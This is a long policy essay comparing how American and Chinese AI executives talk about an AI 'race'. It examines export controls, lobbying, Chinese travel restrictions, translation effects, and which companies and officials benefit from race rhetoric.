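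The chip trade divides the AI industry in both countries. In the United States, Nvidia sells chips and wants open trade, while Anthropic buys them and wants export controls. In China, by contrast, the buyers want trade and the chipmakers gain from controls. When Nvidia cannot sell to Alibaba, Anthropic benefits because its competitors get fewer chips, and Huawei benefits because it gets more customers.

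Some Chinese companies seek American chips while also making or buying Chinese ones. Alibaba wanted Nvidia's H200s and also launched its own AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E, in early 2026. ByteDance bought H200s while accounting for more than half of the orders at Cambricon, a Chinese chipmaker. Such companies can praise self-reliance and lobby for imports without contradicting themselves, since they need all the chips they can get.

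### China's own export controls

Beijing has also begun to restrict what Chinese AI companies can send abroad. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry reportedly discussed export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The consultancy Trivium China thought the controls could change how Chinese companies release model weights.

On October 16 two ministries published a draft that adds 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology in large models trained on sensitive national data, and in AI agents that serve defense, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It also covers design methods for stacked AI chips, the kind of engineering Ren relies on to make up for weaker manufacturing.

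AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted technology overseas but not access through a programming interface. A Chinese lab could therefore sell a customer in Brazil access to a model running on its own servers, but it might need a license to install the same model in the customer's data center.

The official explanation, which avoids race language, is that the revision is routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Analysts told Global Times that China used to depend on imported technology and now exports it as well, so it has more to protect. The draft appeared while the two governments were making progress in AI safety talks, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI*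 (2026). Still, a government that wants to keep core technology in the country evidently believes that rivals would gain from it, which is also Washington's reason for controlling chips.

### National and competitive language

Chinese business leaders sometimes speak in national terms. Ren ended his interview by saying that a unified Chinese market would "break through all blockades to achieve great rejuvenation," the Party's term for restoring China's former greatness. The sentence is patriotic and plainly about American pressure, but it is not race language as defined here, because China could become great again without the United States losing anything. Ren came closer to race language when he quoted the American columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote after visiting China, "I've seen the future, and it's not in America." That line puts China ahead of the United States, but Friedman was writing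 about China's strength in manufacturing more than about its AI models.

The best-known phrase about DeepSeek came from Feng Ji, who works outside the AI industry and runs the studio behind the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. In January 2025 he wrote that DeepSeek might be an achievement on the level of 国运, the nation's destiny. Like Alexandr Wang in his advertisement that month, Feng treated one company's model as a national event, but he was celebrating a success and did not call for anyone's defeat. When DeepSeek came under cyberattack the same month, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, offered his company's help. He was taking DeepSeek's side and advertising his own business, but defending a company from hackers does not imply a contest between countries.

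Chinese companies speak more sharply when they are sanctioned. When Washington put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, restricting the American technology it could buy, the company said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. It also promised to keep taking part in global AI competition, and the competition it described was among companies. A company under sanctions has to reassure its customers and investors, so Zhipu's statement is poor evidence that the sanctions did little harm.

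Alibaba's leaders are ambitious without being nationalistic. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Wu was describing what Alibaba wanted to build and sell, though some Americans would hear an announcement that China had entered the race to AGI. Joe Tsai's rejection of a race between countries supports the commercial reading.

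The clearest arms-race image comes from a Chinese cybersecurity analyst whom Anthropic quotes. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. This is close to race language, since each side's weapon threatens the other. But the analyst was not an executive, and was reacting to an American model rather than asking Beijing for a policy.

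## Why American executives speak of a race more openly

The analyst's comparison of Mythos Preview to a Gatling gun was unusual, since Chinese AI executives seldom use such images in public. American executives often do, at least when they want something from Washington. The contrast may be less clear than these examples suggest, because it is easy to pick examples that fit.

### How strong the difference is

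Nobody seems to have counted how often American and Chinese AI executives talk about an AI race in their own languages, and the closest studies measure other things.

*Mainframes*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for descriptions of AI as a competition. It sorted the descriptions by whether they explained the state of the world, criticized the idea of a competition, or tried to motivate a change. Most were explanations. The Americans who most often used the idea to motivate a change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

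That fits what executives later did in Washington, but the study ends three years before ChatGPT's release, includes no Chinese-language articles, and counts races between companies as well as between countries, so it cannot show that Chinese executives talk differently.

Two newer studies cover both countries but not their executives. Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, analyzed government documents and found support for the expectation that the US–China race would intensify. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) used Google's Gemini model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents about the wider rivalry. It found that American language became adversarial in March 2018 and Chinese language in May 2019, and that both shifts lasted. Confrontational American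 statements predicted a harder Chinese posture later, while China's statements about its own strength, interests and national pride did not.

Beyond these studies, the only evidence is the conflicting impressions of people who follow the subject. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the stronger versions of the race story are "nearly exclusively promoted in the West." CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes the two countries as racing to AGI and attributes that goal to both Chinese companies and the Chinese government. Both could be right, since Chinese companies could be racing without talking about it.

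A fair comparison would match three things:

- **Speakers.** Nvidia's chief executive belongs with Huawei's, and the head of OpenAI with the head of Zhipu.
- **Occasions.** *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), which compares essays by two American AI chiefs, keeps to one genre because a shareholder letter and congressional testimony follow different conventions. Much of the best-known American race language comes from testimony, advertisements and letters to the White House, while the Chinese remarks come mostly from interviews and technology conferences. Earnings calls would be a better match, since Microsoft and Alibaba both hold them every quarter.
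- **Languages.** Researchers would have to read the originals. Chinese has one word for competition in general, 竞争, and another for a contest or race, 竞赛, and a translator can turn either into "race."

The researchers should also report race language as a share of everything each executive said, because some executives speak in public far more than others.

Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that many American executives have publicly asked their government for a policy so that their country can beat China, while there are very few examples of Chinese executives asking their government for a policy to beat the United States. It is much less clear that American executives are more eager than Chinese executives to come first.

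Six explanations of the difference follow, starting with the one that has the most support.

### American companies ask for policy in public

American companies seek favorable policy through hearings, published comments, advertisements and election spending. Chinese companies mostly deal with officials in private. If this is why they talk differently, American executives should use race language mainly when they want something from Washington.

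Mark Zuckerberg's public stance on China changed as his goals did. In 2016 he went jogging around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer describes as a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. Two years later, when he was trying to prevent regulation, he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors.

In 2017, Sam Altman privately warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" as he sought billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch." The private setting suggests that wanting something from the government leads executives to talk about a race more than having an audience does.

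American politicians also encourage this language. The Senate committee named its May 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race" before any of the four executives spoke (UTS, 2025). In June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to an article on Senator Jim Banks's office website, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026). An executive who wants help from these politicians has good reason to describe the request in their terms. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done, though the fight over state AI laws suggests this doesn't always work.

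Differences among the American companies fit this explanation too. *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), the Chinese news site Guancha's summary of a Guardian article, calls Dario Amodei the loudest advocate of a hard line on China. Altman and Zuckerberg treat the contest more as a matter of business and economics. Demis Hassabis, who runs a London-based lab inside Google, rarely mentions China in public, and Google has other people to lobby Washington. When Jensen Huang asks for permission to sell chips, he says America must win, but he dismissed the idea of a race with an endpoint while defending Chinese models.

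Hassabis's role explains his silence better than Google's interests alone, since Google wants data centers and lighter regulation as much as its rivals do. But he is only one person, and he may just dislike the subject.

There is less evidence about what Chinese executives say in private. In mid-2026 China's Commerce Ministry led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials discussed limiting foreign access to the best models, making leaks of AI technology an offense under the national security law, and restricting who can fund AI start-ups. Reuters learned this from three people who were not authorized to talk, and none of the companies commented. The executives may have told the ministry that China had to beat America, or they may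 have asked it to let them keep serving foreign customers.

Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 is a counterexample. He has said publicly that China needs to develop its own Mythos. His company is a major supplier to government clients, so he was making the kind of argument that American executives make to Washington.

R. David Edelman gave a different account on the Brookings podcast. He called race language in the United States something of an after-the-fact rationalization of policy, and said the race was "more instrumentalized" in the United States and "more baked into the dynamic in China." If he is right, Chinese companies may talk less about a race partly because they don't need to persuade officials in Beijing that there is one.

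### Chinese executives run political risks

Chinese executives also have reason to leave foreign policy to the government. Officially, China favors cooperation on AI. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping again stressed open source and AI as a public good, according to Asia Society. In a September article in the state newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts criticized Washington's "winner-takes-all" view of technology (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). A chief executive who declared that China must defeat America would undercut that message.

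The government can also make life very difficult for an executive who annoys it. Its control over travel has grown steadily since DeepSeek released R1:

- DeepSeek employees began handing in their passports soon after the release, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Around the same time, the authorities warned leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. They feared leaks, American takeovers, and the arrest of executives as diplomatic leverage.
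- In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had bought for $2 billion. Both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, as reported in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase the next month.
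- By May, founders, researchers and executives doing advanced AI work at private companies needed approval to travel abroad, according to Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026).
- In September the government extended the rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

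These measures are meant to keep technology and talent in China, not to punish speech. But an executive who needs official permission to take their children abroad will think carefully before commenting on relations with the United States. The evidence is indirect, because none of these reports describes officials disciplining an AI executive for calling AI development a race or telling one not to.

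Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that public debate about AI in China is quiet because of "control, not consent." The argument covers more than race language, but it gives reason not to take an executive's silence for agreement with the official line. Lin Junyang's remark that estimating China's chances was "a dangerous question" is the most direct sign of caution from an executive, though he was worried about sounding too negative rather than too hostile to America.

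The official line is also more competitive than Xi's speech suggests. The government has wanted to lead the world in AI since 2017, and its news agency celebrated R1 for putting China ahead. An executive who only wanted to please Beijing could therefore talk about overtaking the United States, and some companies openly say they want to. In *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, Liza Lin (2026) reported in September that the leading Chinese AI companies aimed to surpass the United States, and that Chinese developers dismissed American alarm about AI as hypocrisy. Political risk explains why Chinese executives don't make threats or demand a tougher foreign policy, but it doesn't make them hide their ambitions.

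### Chinese companies need foreign chips and customers

A company that wants to buy from Americans or sell to them has a commercial reason not to talk about defeating America. If that reason affects what executives say, the Chinese companies with the most business to lose abroad should be the most conciliatory, and those the US government has already sanctioned should speak more freely.

The best-known cases fit this explanation. Joe Tsai, whose company wants Nvidia's chips and foreign customers, says AI should not be a race between countries. Ren Zhengfei, whose company has been under sanctions since 2019, talks about breaking through blockades. Asia Society reports that Chinese labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so more companies now have something to lose. Edelman says American companies that run Chinese models are already uncomfortable about it. They would find it much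 harder to explain their choice to a congressional committee if the model's maker had promised to beat the United States.

But sanctions do not always make people outspoken. Geopolitechs' *Chinese AI entrepreneurs in conversation* describes a discussion that included Zhang Wen, the founder of the chip company Biren, and Xu Bing of the AI company SenseTime. Both companies are on the US Entity List. Zhang joked that his next business might be a restaurant, and that he didn't know whether it would affect McDonald's but hoped to avoid sanctions. Xu said China had about a tenth of America's computing power and could close the gap by investing. Neither man had much American business left to protect, so they may have been careful for political reasons, or just polite.

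Wanting to do business in China seems to affect how hostile an executive is willing to sound. American executives provide a cleaner test of this than Chinese ones, because Huang and Amodei do not have to fear the Communist Party. Huang wants to sell to China and defends Chinese AI. Amodei's company does not offer its models there, and he takes the hardest line of any major AI executive. Zuckerberg's change between 2016 and 2018 also fits, since he was friendly while he hoped to enter the Chinese market. Huang still uses race language, but he uses it to argue for more sales to China.

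Fear of sanctions may also have kept Chinese executives away from American officials. In July 2026 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made their first visit of its kind to China in seven years. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that China's biggest technology companies did not meet them. Analysts saw this as part of Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy.

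The companies had their own reasons to decline. In 2024 the commission had advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The commission's members were collecting material for their next report to Congress, and they arrived in China while the US government was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models.

Chinese labs did meet with some Americans that year. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and others received a group of American and British AI experts and writers, whose trip included nine days of conversations. One of the visitors warns in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. It is easier to make one on people who write about models than on people who advise Congress on national security.

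Chinese executives have another reason to be careful, because Americans quote their complaints about the shortage of foreign chips as evidence for export controls. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that "China's own AI leaders confirm the impact of export controls," citing their worry that a lack of compute would leave China further behind. At a Johns Hopkins debate on chip controls, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, argued that the controls gave America a real advantage. According to IT Brief New Zealand, she quoted Liang Wenfeng: "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

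It is reasonable to quote Liang, who knew how many chips his company needed and was not speaking to Americans. But Anthropic treats complaints like his as evidence that the controls work, while dismissing Chinese claims that the controls are futile as propaganda. It says the main people in China who make those claims seem to be officials and state media, who are "likely angling to influence US policymakers."

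This has some basis, because Chinese officials do want the controls lifted. But if only statements that support one conclusion count as evidence, Chinese statements cannot test whether the controls work. Independent measurements of chip supplies and model performance are a better test because they don't require guessing a speaker's motives.

Almost any answer can therefore hurt the executives. Saying the chip shortage is severe gives Washington a reason to keep the controls. Denying it may not convince Americans, and it gives Beijing a reason to refuse imports the company needs. Talking about a race would be the worst choice, because a promise to overtake America could easily be quoted at the next Senate hearing.

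Keeping quiet carries the least risk, although even silence can be taken as evidence. After his trip, the commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said the failure to get meetings with leading technology companies was "itself a data point."

Nobody has shown that Chinese executives say less because Americans quote them. Yan Junjie openly blamed limited computing power for M4's weaknesses, perhaps because he thought giving his investors and customers an explanation mattered more than how Washington might use it.

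### Americans expect more from AGI

Many American executives expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, which would make coming second a disaster. *Against racing to AGI* notes that Altman and Amodei both say the world would be more democratic if democracies developed AGI first. Kyle Chan of Brookings describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled," and Chinese planners mostly write about AI as a tool for improving the economy.

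The main evidence is in two Chinese policy documents. The government's AI+ plan, announced in August 2025, is about using AI in fields such as manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and does not mention AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence," wording that Transformer finds cautious. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the Five-Year Plan treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks.

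The AI+ plan's omission of AGI is weak evidence that Beijing considers AGI unimportant. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke said that the plan doesn't mention chips either, and that the government understands the importance of both. Beijing clearly cares about chips, since the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through export controls, with a focus on semiconductors, as Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. A focus on diffusion doesn't rule out race language either. Another speaker at the Davos discussion said China wanted to "win the race" to create value with AI quickly.

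The expectations of influential people in China are better evidence. Most of the government's leading policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, according to The Wire China. Several prominent Chinese scientists think it will require robots or other machines that learn by acting in the physical world. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, once predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034, at a time when Elon Musk was predicting 2026 (CNBC, republished by Awesome Capital, 2026). If AGI arrives slowly, through factories and robots, there may be no moment when one country wins.

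Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. This gap may be further evidence that Alibaba expects less from AGI, or Alibaba may simply have less money and be unable to buy enough chips.

This explanation does not explain well who uses race language. Several Chinese executives say they want AGI, and their statements don't require America to lose. High Capacity's examples of Chinese tech leaders who aim for AGI include Liang, who said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI," and Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, who says his company was not founded simply to make money. Tencent's Yao Shunyu wants to build a "long-term AGI organization" in China.

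Some people in the United States who doubt that AGI is close still talk about winning. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction" but wanted America to win what he described as a race for market share. Hassabis, by contrast, leads a lab whose goal is AGI but rarely mentions China.

Executives' willingness to speak of a race may depend on what they expect AGI to bring, not only on whether they are pursuing it. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Transformer that in the United States achieving AGI is "a heroic narrative" in which one lab reaches a frontier and opens a new era for humanity, and that he sees little of this in China. An executive who believes that story has much more reason to fear coming second than one who expects AGI to be a very good product. This explains why Amodei sets a deadline of 2028 and asks for a commanding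 lead, but not why Zuckerberg brought up China to defend facial recognition.

### Translation and selective quotation

Journalists and translators exaggerate the contrast when they choose the humblest Chinese remarks and the most aggressive American ones. If this selection were responsible for much of the contrast, the executives should sound more alike in full transcripts in the original language.

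To some extent, American executives do speak of a race more openly. Semafor reported after the AGI-Next summit that some of China's top minds in AI saw only a "slim chance" of catching up with America, and it listed Tencent among the companies whose representatives sounded cautious. But in ChinaTalk's transcript, Tencent's Yao, the most optimistic person on the panel, called the chance of a Chinese company leading the world "quite high," although he also listed serious obstacles. Readers who saw only the headline would have missed his optimism.

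Guancha treated the American executives similarly. Its summary's headline translates roughly as "'China Must Not Catch Up': American AI Giants Grow More Hawkish." The summary covers Huang and Hassabis, who do not fit the headline, in part of one sentence. It then states that China's view of AI has always been "rational and pragmatic," without quoting any Chinese executive.

Translation can also make the two countries sound more alike. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is close to "general-purpose artificial intelligence." High Capacity finds that Chinese officials often seem to mean ordinary AI when they use it. Liang used the English letters "AGI." Translating both as "AGI" makes Chinese officials' views sound closer to those of Silicon Valley executives than they are.

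Selective quotation makes the Chinese side look more modest, but journalists do not always choose humble Chinese quotations. The Austrian site that published Liza Lin's article wrote in its headline that Chinese companies want to surpass the United States "koste es, was es wolle" (whatever it costs). The Americans also wrote their own race language, without a translator, in Alexandr Wang's advertisement, OpenAI's submission to the White House and Anthropic's policy paper.

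### Leaders defend and followers catch up

The explanation with the least support is also the simplest: American executives talk about defending a lead because their labs are ahead, and Chinese executives talk about catching up because theirs are behind. This accounts well for the talk of catching up, but it does not explain the talk of a race.

Americans have often spoken of a race when they were behind, and being behind made their language more urgent. The United States threw itself into the space race after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. OpenAI warned of an "electron gap" because China builds power plants much faster than the United States does. On the Brookings podcast, Edelman asked how America had lost "the 5G race," the contest over the latest generation of mobile networks.

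Chinese companies also lead in some areas but don't talk about defending their lead. By April 2026, Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Alibaba's Qwen had also become more popular than Meta's Llama, previously the standard open model, but Tsai did not call these gains a victory for China.

A company's position may still matter over time, in which case Chinese executives should become more combative as the capability gap narrows. Liza Lin's report on their ambitions appeared in September 2026, two months after Kimi K3 led some analysts to estimate the gap at only weeks. That timing is consistent with such a change, but one article cannot establish it. A count of Chinese executives' statements since 2023, compared with the capability gap at the time of each, could show whether the change occurred.

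## Who gains and who loses from race language

American executives use race language mostly when they want something from Washington. Some researchers argue that the race with China is largely a fiction that benefits the people who promote it. Many of those people do benefit, but that alone doesn't show they are insincere or wrong about China.

### Research on who promotes the race

The most detailed study is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. It traces how technology companies and investors used competition with China to pursue the policies they wanted. Liu's summary in Transformer, which Hashim edits, covers 2017 to the spring of 2026 and draws on advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and interviews.

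Liu describes two groups that used the same story to promote very different policies. The first, influential under President Biden, included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the research organizations CSET and RAND, and Dario Amodei. It wanted to keep advanced chips from China, partly because it expected AGI to bring lasting dominance. The second, influential under President Trump, includes Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. It wants lighter regulation and more exports of American technology.

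People from both groups have held government jobs. Tarun Chhabra advised the Biden White House on technology before joining Anthropic, and Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI before he took over Trump's White House science office.

A history like this can show who asked for a policy and who got it. It is weaker evidence that their requests led to it, because officials had their own reasons to worry about China. The critics also have ties to some of the people they write about. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND, gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

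The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gives examples in *US-China AI Race* (2023) of companies citing China to oppose antitrust and privacy laws. In 2021 a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former defense officials then signed a letter making a similar argument, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

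By 2025 the industry wanted more than protection from regulation. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a shift toward subsidies, public investment and export controls. It also calls the race a "double-edged sword" for the industry, because export controls closed a huge market to companies such as Nvidia.

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the strongest claim, writing in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He thinks the story is dangerous because it could come true if enough people act on it. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argued that the race to AGI is between American companies.

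He had raised the danger years earlier. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, which could lead developers to cut corners on safety. At the time, he and Cave thought the rhetoric also reflected "real shifts in strategy," including China's new ambition to lead the field. His later argument is consistent with this. Although the word "fiction" makes it sound broader, it denies that China is racing for dominance through AGI, not that the two countries are rivals.

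### What each company stands to gain

The companies differ in what they say about China and in how they would profit from the policies they want.

| Company | What it says about China | What it asks for | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | China could overtake democracies economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation | Weaker Chinese competitors, less competition for scarce chips |
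| OpenAI | The Communist Party is determined to overtake America by 2030 | Faster construction of power plants and data centers, free use of copyrighted work, protection from state laws | Cheaper electricity and data, fewer lawsuits |
| Nvidia | America wins when the world's developers, including China's, use American chips | Permission to sell in China | Billions of dollars in sales |
| Meta | Rules that hold back American companies help Chinese ones | Lighter regulation, no breakup | Lower costs, keeping the company whole |
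| Palantir | Either America owns AI or China and Russia do | More military spending on AI | Defense contracts |
| Scale AI | China spends more on AI than America does | More military spending on AI, more public money for data and compute | Defense contracts, sales of data |

Defense contracts are the most direct reward. According to Transformer, Palantir, which supplies AI to militaries, won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI got a $249 million deal in 2022. Both had urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and its budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. (The $10 billion is a ceiling, so Palantir may receive much less.)

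Other companies have moved closer to the military too. AI Now reports that OpenAI changed its policy to allow military use of its tools, Meta offered its Llama models for national security work in November 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons in February 2025.

The companies also spend money on politics. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration fund, and Sam Altman and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, each gave the same amount personally. Leading the Future and its affiliates raised much more, $125 million in half a year. Meta gave the American Edge Project more than $85 million and has launched two super PACs of its own. Companies give to politicians for many reasons, so these sums are better evidence of how much they care about AI policy than of their reliance on race language.

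Nvidia has a lot of money at stake in China. When Washington began requiring licenses for the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold inventory, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which argues for a complete ban on sales, cites $16 billion in Chinese orders for American chips.

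But those figures may overstate what the controls cost Nvidia. A May analysis by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that chip manufacturing had become a bottleneck, so each chip sold to China is one that an American company can't buy. If so, Nvidia could sell many of those chips to other customers instead. The shortage also gives Anthropic and OpenAI a financial reason to favor controls, since fewer buyers should mean lower prices.

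### Three claims that critics often merge

A company that benefits from race language may still believe what it says, and it may be right. Critics often conflate the claim that a company benefits from this language with the claims that it uses the language in order to benefit and that what it says is false.

The table supports only the first claim. It also shows why that claim can't establish the third, since Anthropic and Nvidia would profit from opposite chip policies and at least one of them must be wrong.

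Evidence for the second claim has to come from what executives say in private, what they give up, and whether their views change with their interests. When Mark Zuckerberg testified in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to reply that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies." He may have believed this, since people also prepare sincere answers to difficult questions.

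The third claim depends on the facts about China, and several warnings have proved wrong or misleading. Eric Schmidt predicted in 2017 that China would catch up in AI by 2020 and that "by 2025 they will be better than us," according to AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*. Chinese models were still months behind in 2026. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said people were concerned about the power of Chinese technology companies because nobody was going to break them up. China did not break them up, but it soon took a tougher antitrust line with Alibaba and Tencent.

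Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He probably meant government spending, because private spending is much higher in the United States. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years.

American executives have also used China's rules to make opposite arguments. OpenAI suggested that Chinese companies would escape the burdens American ones face. But *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes Rijul Gupta, who ran the American company DeepMedia AI, warning senators at a hearing against adopting "regulations that China has put in place." Each wanted to avoid certain rules, though Gupta accepted that the government had to do something.

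Other warnings are accurate. The Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI, Chinese labs are only months behind, and the Chinese state uses AI for repression. The least supported warning is that China is racing to reach AGI first so it can dominate the world. Beijing may secretly have such a plan, but nobody has produced good evidence of one.

### Testing whether the speakers believe it

The case against Altman is the strongest. In 2017 he warned of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project." One intelligence official judged the warning to be a sales pitch for public funding, and it also appears to have been false. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of such a project in 2025, and Liu reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize compute, as a state-led project would require.

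That is good evidence for all three claims, but it doesn't prove that Altman was lying. The official was inferring his motives, and Transformer was repeating a story from The New Yorker. China announced its plan to lead in AI that same year, and Altman may have misinterpreted it or believed a rumor. He was still responsible for checking a specific claim that he was using to ask for public money.

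Anthropic is harder to judge because its position has cost it revenue. In September 2025 it stopped selling to any company, wherever it is based, that is more than half owned by companies from China or other countries Anthropic does not serve. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $5 billion, so the ban may have cost it between 2 and 6 percent of that.

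Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese-owned companies also served its own interests. Without the ban, Anthropic would have been in the embarrassing position of asking Nvidia to give up Chinese customers while selling to Chinese-owned companies itself. Those companies' foreign subsidiaries could also have helped Chinese labs distill its models. And if the ban helped persuade Washington to tighten controls, the benefit to Anthropic could make up for the lost sales. Anthropic might therefore have imposed the ban whether it believed its warnings or was only being strategic.

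Chhabra's career is better evidence. Before he joined Anthropic, he was among the people behind the key work on the 2022 export controls, according to WIRED, so his Anthropic salary can't explain why he first supported them. Anthropic may have hired him because of his views.

A more demanding test would be whether a company supports a policy that follows from its argument but would hurt it a lot. Amodei's request for slower development comes close, because it would limit Anthropic's own models. But no such limit is in force, so Anthropic has not had to bear most of that harm.

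Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that "the free world's very survival" depended on the race to AGI, and he called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power. Shortly afterward he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. Transformer put the fund's assets at more than $1.5 billion.

His fund is good evidence that he expects AI to need enormous amounts of power and computing, because he loses money if it doesn't. It is much weaker evidence that he believes in the Chinese threat, because the fund would profit from a construction boom whether American companies were racing China or each other. The fund also gives him a reason not to change his mind in public, since his investors are paying for the forecast.

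Wang and Schmidt have themselves argued against racing. With the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, they wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials in an AI race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind a rival. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, they compared this to "global Russian roulette." Less than two months earlier, Wang had told Trump that America must win the AI war.

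The two statements are compatible if Wang wanted America to win without taking such risks. But he left the danger out of his advertisement's headline, where it would have weakened the pitch. This suggests that an executive can mislead people by omission even when he believes everything he says, a problem the three claims don't cover.

### Officials and Chinese chipmakers

American officials also benefit from race language. Pointing to a rival helps the Pentagon argue for a larger budget and lets politicians of both parties support the same spending. It can also make caution look irresponsible. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to integrate AI into various systems, saying that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

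*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of academic and policy writing, found that the narrative's main driver was the treatment of AI as a security matter by governments and policy commentators who see it as useful for both civilian and military purposes. This finding counts against the idea that Silicon Valley invented the race and persuaded Washington of it. It fits better with Liu's evidence that people moved back and forth between the two.

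In China, the clearest winners are Huawei and other chipmakers. American talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to Nvidia's chips helps Beijing argue that buying them is dangerous. In August 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia over an alleged hidden capability in its chips, which Nvidia denied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) judged that the truth of the allegation mattered less than the signal it sent, and expected bans on government purchases and a harder push for self-sufficiency. Chinese chipmakers gain customers from such suspicions even if they are unfounded.

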